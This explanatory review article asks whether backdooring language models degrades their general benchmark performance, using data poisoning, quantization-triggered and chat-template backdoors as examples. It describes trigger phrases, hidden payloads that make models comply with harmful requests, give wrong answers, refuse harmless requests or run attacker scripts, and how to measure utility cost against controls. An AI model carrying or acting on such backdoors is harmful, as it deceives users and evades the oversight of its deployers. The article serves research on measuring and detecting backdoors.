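# Does backdooring a language model damage its general performance? Utility cost, TruthfulQA and detection

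## What is a backdoor, and what would it mean for one to cost performance?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Installing one alters the model, which can damage it. So researchers who build backdoors usually check both whether the hidden behaviour works and how installing it affected the model's ordinary abilities and truthfulness when the trigger is absent.

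Khilar (2026), for example, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trains an open language model to name capital cities. The model has 360 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In many of the questions, the user also suggests an answer, such as asking for the capital of Peru and adding that it might be Quito. The model learns to answer Lima anyway. But in some of the training examples, Khilar puts "Quartz ledger:" before the question and replaces the right answer with the user's suggestion. The trained model answers Lima to the ordinary question, but Quito when "Quartz ledger:" comes before it.

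The phrase is the *trigger*. Agreeing with the user's wrong guess is the *target behaviour*, which security papers often call the payload. The *poisoning rate* is the fraction of training examples that contain both. Here it was 12.5% of a training set with twelve examples for each of 171 facts.

The *attack success rate* is the share of test prompts, normally containing the trigger, on which the target behaviour appears. Khilar reports a rate near 1.00 on 96 prompts. *Clean accuracy* is the share of trigger-free prompts on which the backdoored model behaves as it should. It was about 0.88 on another 96 prompts, the same as without the backdoor. But each prompt counts for about one percentage point, so a test this small could hardly detect a loss of a point or two.

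A precise backdoor also has to ignore phrases that resemble the trigger. Khilar's training data included decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which share a word with the trigger but lead to honest answers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures this with *near-trigger accuracy*, the share of prompts containing a phrase similar to the trigger on which the model still behaves normally. *Leakage* is when the target behaviour, or a related one, appears without the trigger.

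None of these scores covers the rest of what a model can do. The wider notion is *utility*, meaning performance on ordinary tasks with no trigger present, and the usual stand-in for it is a benchmark score. A common choice is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects with four options per question. The *utility cost* of a backdoor is then a subtraction:

utility cost = utility of the comparison model − utility of the backdoored model

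A positive number means the backdoored model does worse than the comparison model. The comparison model may be the *base model*, before any backdoor training, or a *clean control*, which is the base model after the same fine-tuning without the poisoned examples. The result can depend on which one is used.

### How a backdoor gets in

A language model consists of many matrices of numbers, called weights. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. Fine-tuning then adjusts them using a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as following instructions or naming capitals. At each step of either process, the training program compares the model's output with the wanted answer and changes the weights slightly to make that answer more likely. If W₀ is a matrix before fine-tuning and W is the same matrix afterward, the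 difference W − W₀ is the total change fine-tuning made to it. In the capital-city model, most of this difference concerns capitals and some concerns "Quartz ledger:", but the two are not stored separately.

That mixing is the reason to expect a backdoor to reduce performance. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the first studies of backdoors in neural networks, describes an attack that would avoid it. The attacker would leave the original network alone, add a second network that detects the trigger, and add a final layer that overrides the original output when the trigger is present. Outputs for ordinary inputs would stay the same. But the user normally fixes the network's design in advance, so the attacker must fit the trigger detector into the same weights that process ordinary inputs.

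Attackers have three main ways to reach those weights. One is the pretraining data, much of which comes from the public web, where anyone can post. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on a corpus that was 0.1% poison, then fine-tuned them on clean data to run commands in a terminal as agents. The trigger, a file path containing the word "anthropic", was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of the triggered test prompts.

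Even 0.1% of a large corpus is a lot of text for an outsider to plant. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They could backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters using 250 documents, but 100 were too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so a poisoning rate is hard to interpret without the size of the dataset.

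An attacker could also insert a backdoor through fine-tuning data. Developers often collect this data through outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues point out that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less. An insider could also tamper with the data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an employee who adds backdoor examples to the training set and deletes them after training.

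Finally, the model builder may be the attacker. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) considers a builder who fine-tunes an existing model to speak well or badly of some topic and then shares it on a platform such as Hugging Face. Because no one else curates the data, this attacker can poison any share of the fine-tuning examples, up to all of them.

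### Why attackers want performance preserved

A malicious builder needs people to use the model. Das and colleagues assume that users will adopt it if its utility is high and that they may check this with an MMLU score, so they list strong benchmark performance as one of the attacker's goals. Another goal, confusingly called "costliness", is that removing the backdoor should damage the model. This damage is separate from any caused by the backdoor itself.

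Gu and colleagues had already defined the adoption test, in which the user measures the delivered model's accuracy on a held-out validation set and accepts the model only if that accuracy reaches some target *a\**. A backdoored model that falls short is "immediately rejected by the user". The attacker therefore only has to pass the tests that users actually run, and an ability that nobody tests can get worse without putting the attack at risk.

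Other people install backdoors for benign reasons and want the rest of the model intact because they intend to use it. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) studies triggers that unlock a privileged response mode or make a model identify itself, and it too measures utility alongside how often the trigger works.

The requirement that a backdoor preserve overall performance entered the field with image classifiers in 2017. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) observed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that most earlier research on poisoned training data concerned attackers who wanted to degrade the whole model. A backdoor attacker wants overall performance to hold because a system that works normally is harder to catch. Chen and colleagues added five poisoned photographs to the roughly 600,000 in a face-recognition system's training set, so that it would mistake one person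 for another. The attack succeeded in all ten trials, and accuracy on ordinary faces ranged from 97.50% to 97.85%, against 97.83% for the unpoisoned system. With 1,154 poisoned images, each with a very faint Hello Kitty picture blended into it, accuracy on ordinary faces fell to 95.59%.

*BadNets*, which appeared a few months earlier, reported superficially similar results. A backdoored network for reading handwritten digits made at most 0.17 percentage points more errors on clean images than a network without the backdoor. In a second experiment, a backdoor made a traffic-sign detector read stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a small sticker on them. Average accuracy was 90.0% without a backdoor and 89.3%, 87.1% or 90.2% with one, depending on whether the sticker showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The utility costs were therefore 0.7, 2.9 and −0.2 points. But accuracy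 on genuine speed-limit signs, the category the attack made the detector assign to stop signs, fell in all three backdoored networks, and in the bomb version it fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. So even in a system with three categories, the damage could be concentrated close to the target behaviour while average accuracy changed much less.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, provide a simple baseline. They used two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They stamped a small white square on the corner of some training images, relabelled those images as class 0, and trained three classical classifiers (logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest) at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The attack succeeded 96.67% to 100% of the time. Clean accuracy on MNIST stayed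 within 1.15 points of the unpoisoned classifiers. The largest drop in clean accuracy on either dataset was 3.3 points, for the support vector machine on Fashion-MNIST at the 20% rate.

For comparison, they also corrupted labels at random, without a trigger. At the same 20% rate, this lowered logistic regression's accuracy on MNIST by 7.05 points. The random forest's accuracy barely changed under either treatment. They used one random seed and 2,000 test images, so a one-point difference is about twenty images, and the smaller changes may well be due to chance. The overall pattern agrees with the 2017 finding that a working backdoor usually does little or no damage to a classifier's average performance.

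### Why a language model makes the question harder

Accuracy on new digits measures nearly all of a digit reader's performance, because reading digits is its only task. A language model is used for many tasks, so the capital-city model could still score 0.88 on the capital-city test after becoming worse at arithmetic.

"Clean accuracy" also means different things in different papers. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and measured clean accuracy as the share of trigger-free outputs that do not switch language. A model could write English nonsense and still get a perfect score. In their refusal experiment, clean accuracy measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests when the trigger is absent. These are sensible checks that the backdoor stays hidden, but they don't measure the model's general performance.

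Many language-model backdoors make matters worse by targeting dispositions, which have little to do with skill. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When triggered, some stop refusing harmful requests, some turn negative in tone, some label dangerous messages as safe, and some disparage one named person. The trigger can be as small as the token "pls" or as diffuse as a prompt in Gen-Z slang. For the models that disparage a person, the trigger is any discussion of that person (Elon Musk, in this case), with no inserted phrase.

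These models scored close to their clean controls on tests of science and common sense. Their scores changed more on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions where common misconceptions can lead to false answers. Their refusals also changed. One 12-billion-parameter model was supposed to comply with harmful requests only after its trigger, but it complied with 45% of them without the trigger. An auditor who checked only the science and common-sense scores would have passed that model.

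### Three things that go by the name of cost

Results like these should be kept separate from a drop in MMLU, although they are currently grouped together. *Lost ability* means that the model can no longer do something it could do before. In the running example, the backdoored model would fail to answer "Lima" however the question was phrased. *Changed behaviour without lost ability* means that the model can still produce the right answer but no longer does so in the same circumstances. It would still answer "Lima" when simply asked the question, but it would be more inclined to agree with users who suggest Quito, even without "Quartz ledger:" in the prompt. This category also includes a model that starts complying with requests it used to refuse, or one whose tone becomes unpleasant.

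It is often impossible to tell from a single score whether a model has lost knowledge or started to defer to the prompt. If the capital-city model answers Quito to an untriggered prompt that suggests Quito, clean accuracy falls by the same amount in either case. Asking again without the suggestion would show which has happened. The fix depends on the cause, since a model that has lost the fact needs more knowledge, while one that has started to defer needs different training.

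The remaining sense is *deliberately bad output under the trigger*, where poor performance is itself the target behaviour. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to teach models to produce gibberish after a trigger string. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports a subtler version that leaves the weights unchanged and hides the backdoor in the chat template, the code that formats a conversation before the model receives it. When a user's question includes the words "please answer precisely", the template adds a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Accuracy on factual questions for models of the LLaMA family then fell from 0.894 to 0.092. Using either the phrase or the altered template alone changed accuracy by only 0.013 on average. The large drop is the attack's intended effect, so it belongs with the attack success rate. Only lost ability and changed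 behaviour can affect a user who never types the trigger, so only they count as damage to general performance.

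## How is the cost measured, and against which model?

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a base model on a poisoned dataset and its MMLU score falls by three points. The poison may have caused the drop, but fine-tuning on harmless data can also raise or lower a score. To tell which happened, the researcher needs to compare the model with a control fine-tuned the same way without the poison.

Write U for a model's utility. There are then two differences to calculate:

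change from base = U(backdoored) − U(base)

change from control = U(backdoored) − U(control)

Each is a utility cost with its sign reversed, so a negative number means that the backdoored model does worse. Adding and subtracting U(control) connects them:

U(backdoored) − U(base) = [U(control) − U(base)] + [U(backdoored) − U(control)]

Whatever the three models score, the backdoored model's change from base equals the effect of ordinary fine-tuning plus its change from control. The change from control measures the effect of the poison only to the extent that the control's training matched the backdoored model's.

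Someone deciding whether to replace the base model with a downloaded fine-tune cares about the change from the base model, whatever caused it. But finding out whether backdoors damage models requires measuring the change from the control.

### A worked example

The two can even have opposite signs, as they do in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024). The trigger in this study is a deployment condition, *quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Many people quantize the models they download. Egashira and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave normally at full precision and show the target behaviour only after quantization. One backdoor makes the quantized model refuse harmless requests with plausible excuses (over-refusal). Another makes it mention McDonald's in its answers (content injection).

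One test model was Phi-2, a small open model from Microsoft. The over-refusal version refused 0.67% of 1,500 ordinary instructions at full precision and between 23.4% and 29.3% after compression, depending on the format. The benchmark scores below were measured at full precision, where the trigger is absent.

| Phi-2 at full precision | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 56.8 |
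| Clean control | 51.6 | 55.8 |
| Over-refusal backdoor | 49.3 | 53.8 |
| Content-injection backdoor | 53.0 | 55.1 |

On TruthfulQA, the over-refusal model scored 7.9 points higher than the base model but 2.3 points lower than the control, because clean instruction tuning alone had raised the score by 10.2 points. On MMLU, it scored 3.0 points lower than the base and 2.0 points lower than the control, so clean tuning accounts for 1.0 point of the loss from the base.

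The content-injection model scored 11.6 points higher than the base model on TruthfulQA, but only 1.4 points higher than the control. On MMLU, it scored 1.7 points lower than the base and 0.7 points lower than the control. Nearly all of the TruthfulQA gain came with the clean training data, so someone comparing it only with the base model might wrongly conclude that these attacks make a model much more truthful.

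The effect of ordinary fine-tuning also depends on the data, so a single figure for it can't be subtracted in every case. A third backdoor in the same study, trained on programming examples, makes compressed models write insecure code. Phi-2 with that backdoor scored 40.8 on TruthfulQA at full precision, almost the same as the base model.

The Phi-2 control is imperfect. Egashira and colleagues trained their backdoored models in two rounds, one to install the behaviour and another to hide it at full precision, but they trained the control only on the clean examples from the hiding round. The 2.3-point loss may therefore include the effect of the extra training. The base score is also uncertain, since their appendix lists Phi-2 at 37.9 on TruthfulQA and the main tables list it at 41.4. Using the lower figure raises the over-refusal model's gain over the base to 11.4 points but doesn't change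 the 2.3-point loss, which is measured against the control.

### Matching the control

The obvious control is a model trained on the same data with the poisoned examples deleted, which Hughes and colleagues used for each of their configurations. The control then sees slightly less data than the backdoored model. An alternative is to keep every prompt and change only the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses this approach to study harmful fine-tuning without triggers. Its training sets all contain the same 6,000 medical questions and differ only in the share with subtly harmful answers.

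In that study Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, refused 87.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 78.6% after training on correct medical advice and 62.3% after training on harmful advice. So 8.5 points of the 24.8-point fall appeared with harmless training. (The test had only 35 requests, and Kaplan regards the 8.5 points as within the noise.)

For the capital-city model, the same approach would keep the questions that begin with "Quartz ledger:" but give Lima as the answer. This control would learn to ignore the phrase, so comparing the backdoored model with it isolates the performance lost to the target behaviour. A control made by deleting those questions would not be trained on the phrase, so the comparison would isolate the loss from adding the poisoned examples at all. Either control is reasonable if the researcher reports which one they used.

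The models being compared also have to run under the same settings. Kaplan's Qwen model can reason before answering, and one test measured how often it declined to seek more resources or influence than its task needed. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers declined 1.2 points less often than its control, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the same model declined 30.4 points less often than its control. A backdoored model that matches its control in one setting might not match it in another.

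### Four conditions

A full experiment runs both models with and without the trigger.

| | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Clean control | Normal performance after clean fine-tuning | Any effect the trigger has on a model with no backdoor |
| Backdoored model | Utility cost and leakage, when compared with the control | The target behaviour, plus any effect of the trigger itself |

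The clean model with the trigger is the condition that researchers are most likely to leave out. "Quartz ledger:" is an odd way to begin a geography question, and it could confuse a model that has no backdoor. To remove that effect, subtract the control's change from the backdoored model's change:

effect of activating the backdoor = [backdoored with trigger − backdoored without] − [control with trigger − control without]

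This subtraction matters more when the trigger is compression, which can lower scores by itself. Egashira and colleagues also put the McDonald's backdoor into Phi-3, a safety-trained Microsoft model. TruthfulQA was 64.8 for the original, 63.7 for the backdoored model at full precision, and 54.9 for the backdoored model compressed to the 4-bit format FP4. Of the 9.9-point fall, 1.1 points appeared before compression. The other 8.8 could come from the compression, the activated backdoor or both, and separating them requires a compressed Phi-3 with no backdoor. The appendix gives compressed clean scores for Phi-2, Gemma-2b and the StarCoder coding models, but not for Phi-3, so we can't tell how much of the fall the attack caused.

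The indirect evidence is mixed. The backdoored Phi-3 mentioned McDonald's in 72.3% of its answers in an 8-bit format and scored 64.3 on TruthfulQA. In FP4 it mentioned McDonald's in only 46.7% of answers and scored 54.9. If the advertising caused the loss, the 8-bit version should have lost more, so the format seems the more likely cause. However, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, found that 4-bit compression lowered two clean Llama models' single-answer multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA by only 0.5 to 2.7 points. They used other models and compression methods, so their result can't replace the missing Phi-3 control, but it makes a loss of nearly nine points from compression alone look large.

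A successor to the 2024 attack fills this gap for newer models. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, changed the training objective to push the probabilities of normal and harmful answers further apart, which made the target behaviour much more frequent after compression. Their best advertising backdoor worked on 92.4% of test prompts. They also scored the untouched model in every format. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a backdoor that makes the compressed model comply with harmful requests, TruthfulQA came out like this:

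| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Full precision | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 51.47 | 51.74 |
| Backdoored model | 45.01 | 34.34 |

Compression raised the untouched model's score by 0.27 points and lowered the backdoored model's by 10.67, so activating the backdoor accounts for a fall of 10.94 points, a side effect of the target behaviour. A user who never compresses the model could be affected only by the 6.46-point gap at full precision. Song and colleagues had no clean fine-tuned control, so ordinary fine-tuning may explain some or all of that gap. The 2024 study had such a control for Phi-2 but reported its scores only at full precision.

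Converting a clean Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to FP4 lowered its MMLU score from 65.50 to 59.36. Without this control measurement, an auditor could easily have mistaken the six-point loss for damage from a backdoor.

### How much of a difference is noise?

Even with a perfect control, a 2.3-point loss on TruthfulQA may be an accident of which questions the test contains. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible ones. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

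SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of √(0.25/817), or about 1.75 percentage points. The difference between the scores of two models tested independently has a standard error √2 times as large, about 2.47 points. The 95% margin of error for that difference is about 4.8 points (1.96 × 2.47).

Phi-2's 10.2-point gain from clean instruction tuning is well outside that margin, but the two backdoors' changes from control, −2.3 and +1.4 points, are well inside it. MMLU is more informative because its full test set has about 14,000 questions, which gives a margin of roughly 1.2 points for scores like these. If Egashira and colleagues used all of them, the over-refusal model's 2.0-point loss is too large to be explained by question sampling, but the content-injection model's 0.7-point loss could be.

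Treating the two scores as independent, however, ignores the fact that both models answer the same questions. A paired test uses this by comparing the models question by question. The difference on a question is +1 if only the backdoored model answers correctly, −1 if only the other model does, and 0 otherwise. If the models differ in correctness on a share d of the n questions, and the gains and losses nearly balance, the standard error of the overall difference is about √(d/n). With d at 15%, the standard error is 1.36 points, and the 95% margin shrinks from 4.8 points to about 2.7.

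In that case about 123 answers would change. A loss of 2.3 points could mean that 71 went from right to wrong and 52 from wrong to right. That loss would still be just inside the margin, but it would fall outside if fewer than about 11% of answers changed.

The 15% is an assumption, but Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) provide some support for it in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They compressed clean models and counted the answers that changed between right and wrong. Accuracy usually moved by no more than two points, while up to 13.6% of answers changed. The changes nearly cancelled out because models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes more of those, sometimes to the right answer. Fine-tuning disturbs the weights differently from compression, so a backdoor study should measure its own rate.

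*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and suggests a more cautious default margin of error. On most benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference between two models' scores was about as large as the variance of one model's score. On TruthfulQA, that would give a margin of 3.4 points. A backdoored model and its control should agree more than a typical pair, since they start from the same weights and share most of their training data.

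A model that writes out its answers may answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. In Wang's example, a coding test with 164 questions, pairing lowers the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions, so the spread across repeated runs of one benchmark understates the total error.

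The margin determines which observed differences count as significant, but a true difference must be larger than the margin to be detected reliably. For the usual standard of an 80% chance of detection, it must be about 2.8 standard errors. If 15% of answers change, that is 3.8 points on TruthfulQA, and a backdoor that truly lowered the score by 2.3 points would produce a significant result only about 40% of the time. Detecting a one-point drop to the same standard would take nearly 12,000 questions, more than fourteen times as many as TruthfulQA has.

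These formulas also assume the questions are independent. When several questions share a passage or are translations of each other, the real error is larger. Miller found it was three times the naive figure on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

### Why one control run is not enough

Pairing cannot remove the effect of chance in a training run. Fine-tuning usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines them. Changing the seed gives a different model from the same data.

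Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks comparing training datasets for Greek-language reasoning before they checked how much scores varied with the random seed. When they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured.

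If the 68.7 run had been the only clean control, a backdoored model scoring 74 would have seemed to gain five points, whereas either of the other controls would have shown a loss of about two. Comparing ten backdoored models with that one control would have produced ten errors in the same direction, so the control needs several seeds, just as the backdoored model does.

The standard deviation of the three scores was 4.4 points. With one run per side, seed noise of that size gives the difference a standard error of 6.2 points. Five runs per side reduce it to 2.8. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 40 runs per side to detect a 3.2-point effect reliably, which was more than they could run.

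Three runs are too few for a good estimate of this kind, especially when one bad run accounts for most of the spread. In Kaplan's study, pairs of models trained on the same data with different seeds agreed to within their error margins. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that harmfulness scores for a one-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds, and *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found large variation in accuracy on many standard language tasks. The effect of the seed evidently depends on the model, the task and the training, so researchers need to measure it in each study. Egashira and colleagues give only one score for each Phi-2 model, so readers cannot tell whether a two-point loss would persist if the models were retrained.

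### Many comparisons, many false alarms

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. The over-refusal and content-injection experiments each cover two models and two benchmarks, giving eight full-precision comparisons with a control. If the eight were independent and no backdoor had any effect, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. With the roughly 800 models and four benchmarks in Hughes and colleagues' study, about 160 false alarms would be normal. A striking score from one of those models is therefore weak evidence until someone retrains and retests the model.

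*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies two standard corrections for multiple comparisons. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. With eight comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags, which suits a search through hundreds of models where a few mistakes are tolerable.

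Both corrections guard against reporting damage that isn't there. They don't guard against wrongly concluding that a backdoor is harmless, since a stricter threshold or a smaller test makes "no significant loss" easier to obtain. A claim of no damage needs an upper limit on the loss that is consistent with the data. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. For Phi-2's 2.3-point loss, with 15% of answers changing, the interval runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a loss of 0.1. The loss is not significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level, but the result would support only the claim that the backdoor lowers the score by no more than 4.5 points, before accounting for any seed noise.

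### A short protocol

The measured cost also depends on which TruthfulQA score is used, and a single score can mislead. The benchmark has multiple-choice versions, in which the model assigns probabilities to given answers, and a free-text version, in which it writes its own. When Fu and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to two bits, its single-answer multiple-choice score fell from 38.6 to 31.9, but its combined free-text score for truth and informativeness rose from 16.5 to 26.4, mostly because its answers became more informative.

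A study of a backdoor's cost could therefore proceed as follows:

1. Before training, state the smallest loss that would matter and calculate how many questions it takes to detect it.
2. Train a clean control on matched data for the same number of steps. Use several seeds for both the control and the backdoored model.
3. Score the base model, and run every control and backdoored model with and without the trigger, on the same questions and with the same settings.
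4. Compare the models question by question, include the variation between seeds in the error, and correct for the number of comparisons.
5. Where a benchmark allows it, report both multiple-choice and free-text scores.
6. Give each difference with its confidence interval, and claim "no meaningful cost" only if the interval excludes the loss chosen in step 1.

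## How far do general benchmark scores fall?

Few published measurements meet that standard. Researchers usually score one backdoored model once, often against only the base model. Their results still agree fairly well. Without the trigger, most backdoored models score within about three points of the comparison model on general benchmarks, and many of the gaps are too small for the test to detect.

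### Poison during pretraining

The best-matched comparison comes from Souly and colleagues, who used Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released its intermediate checkpoints and training settings. The original model was trained for 143,000 steps. Souly and colleagues took the checkpoint from step 142,000 and trained it for five steps on about 5,000 poisoned passages alone, then for 995 ordinary steps to reach the same total. The poison installed the English-to-German backdoor described earlier. Because the two models share all but the last thousand steps, the original is a nearly ideal clean control.

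They tested both models on eight benchmarks and also listed the scores already published for the clean one.

| Benchmark | Clean, published | Clean, re-run | Backdoored | Backdoored minus re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 68.6 | 68.5 | 68.7 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 33.1 | 32.9 | 32.6 | −0.3 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.7 | +0.6 |
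| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.0 | 75.8 | 75.6 | −0.2 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 63.1 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 0.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | – | 49.6 | 49.7 | +0.1 |
| LAMBADA (a passage's last word) | 68.9 | 68.8 | 69.1 | +0.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 21.5 | 23.0 | 22.0 | −1.0 |

(Souly and colleagues print the published SciQ score as 99.1 but give its difference from the re-run as zero, so they almost certainly meant 91.1.)

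The backdoored model did better than the clean model on four benchmarks, worse on three and the same on one, for an average change of −0.04 points. The largest change was a one-point loss on LogiQA. But the clean model's LogiQA score was 1.5 points higher in the re-run than in the published test. The weights were the same both times, so the difference presumably comes from the testing software or its settings. Compared with the published score, the backdoored model's LogiQA result would be a gain of 0.5 points instead of a loss of 1.0.

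LogiQA couldn't have revealed much damage. It offers four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%. All three scores are below that, so the model had little measurable ability to lose. SciQ, PIQA and LAMBADA are better evidence because the clean model scores well above chance on them. The backdoored model scores within 0.6 points of the clean one on each of these benchmarks.

This is good evidence that a pretraining backdoor can leave general performance almost unchanged, but it comes from one poisoned model, which Souly and colleagues tested only after the 995 clean steps. The backdoor weakened during those steps, and the model had time to recover from any damage. Scores taken straight after the fifth poisoned step might have been lower. When an attacker plants text on the web, though, the model normally gets some clean training after the poison.

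### A clean control that did worse than the backdoored model

The same team's fine-tuning experiment produced much larger changes, in an unexpected direction. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of which taught it to comply with harmful requests after the trigger, and fine-tuned another copy on 1,000 clean examples. The poisoned model complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all those without it. Each model then wrote answers to 100 questions from each of three benchmarks.

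| Correct answers out of 100 | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 84 | 76 |
| Clean control | 50 | 41 | 58 |
| Backdoored model | 75 | 54 | 69 |

The backdoored model scored 20, 30 and 7 points lower than the original, but 25, 13 and 11 points higher than the control. In their main text, Souly and colleagues describe the two fine-tuned models as performing similarly, but over all 300 questions the backdoored model scored 16 points higher than the control, a difference of about four standard errors.

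Some of the drop in score from the original model comes from answer format. The fine-tuning data contained only free-form answers, and the fine-tuned models had trouble replying with the letter of an option. Some explained the answer or discussed why the other options were wrong. In those cases the model may still be able to identify the right answer, so the lower score may reflect a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability.

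Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model held up better because its training data was more varied. This is plausible because they always used equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests that the model should refuse, so a dataset with no poison would presumably contain no refusals either. If so, the two training sets differed by 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of the poison.

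Fine-tuning on a small, narrow dataset lowered the control's scores by as much as 45 points, and a change that large could easily hide a few points of damage from the poison. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the backdoor did no damage, let alone that it helped. Both fine-tuned models also refused more harmless prompts. Out of 100 that sound dangerous, the original model refused 6, the control 29 and the backdoored model 39.

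### Reinforcement learning

An attacker can also install a backdoor without supplying any example answers. *BI-GRPO* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In this version, the model writes eight pairs of answers to each harmful request, one answer in each pair to the plain request and the other to the same request with "SUDO" at the end. A safety classifier then labels every answer. Both answers in a pair score +3 if the plain one is safe and the triggered one is unsafe, and −3 if the reverse is true, before small adjustments for length and format.

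MMLU scores hardly moved after this training, even though Ji and colleagues removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour, so that the triggered answers could change freely. Without the trigger, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 74.1% to 73.6% and Llama-2-7B-Chat from 47.2% to 47.1%, although the backdoor worked on about 99% or more of triggered requests in both. Adding the trigger, "SUDO", to the MMLU questions left Qwen at 73.6% and took Llama to 46.3%.

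Ji and colleagues don't give the number of questions. If they used the full test, both losses without the trigger are well within the margin of error, and a true loss of more than about 1.5 points would be unlikely. They compare the backdoored model with the original, so the 0.5-point loss may include the effect of reinforcement learning in general. Comparing it instead with a control model rewarded for refusing both with and without "SUDO" would isolate the backdoor's effect.

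### Two points on MMLU

Cao, Cao and Chen (2023) found larger losses in an older study, *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*. They wanted a backdoor that would survive later safety training, and they found that long triggers lasted better than short ones. One of their triggers wraps the harmful request in several lines of Shakespeare. They trained on 400 ordinary conversations and 20 harmful requests. Each harmful request appeared twice, once with the trigger and a compliant answer, and once with no trigger and a refusal.

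The MMLU test used 30 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, 1,710 in total. Llama-2-7b-chat's score fell from 46.31% to 44.32%, and Llama-2-13b-chat's from 52.51% to 50.53%. Each model answered about 34 fewer questions correctly.

Sampling error alone could produce a drop of that size. If the two scores are independent, the 95% margin for their difference is about 3.3 points. In a paired comparison, a two-point loss would be significant if fewer than about 18% of the answers changed between right and wrong, which is plausible but can't be checked from the totals. The same loss in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, although this evidence is weaker if, as is probable, both models answered the same questions.

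Even if the loss is real, the backdoor may not have caused it, because both comparisons are with the original model. Cao and colleagues later provided an indirect check when they tested whether the backdoor would survive more fine-tuning. They trained the backdoored models on 20 refusals and 400 ordinary conversations, all without triggers. The lightest version of this training lowered MMLU by another 0.9 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger, and the heaviest lowered it by 2.9 and 2.6. Clean training on similar data therefore lowered MMLU about as much as the attack had, so ordinary fine-tuning could explain the whole two-point loss.

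The timing weakly supports the same explanation. After one pass through the poisoned data, the smaller model had already lost a point on MMLU, though the trigger worked on only 21.7% of requests. After two more passes, the trigger worked on 96.3% of requests and the model had lost one more point.

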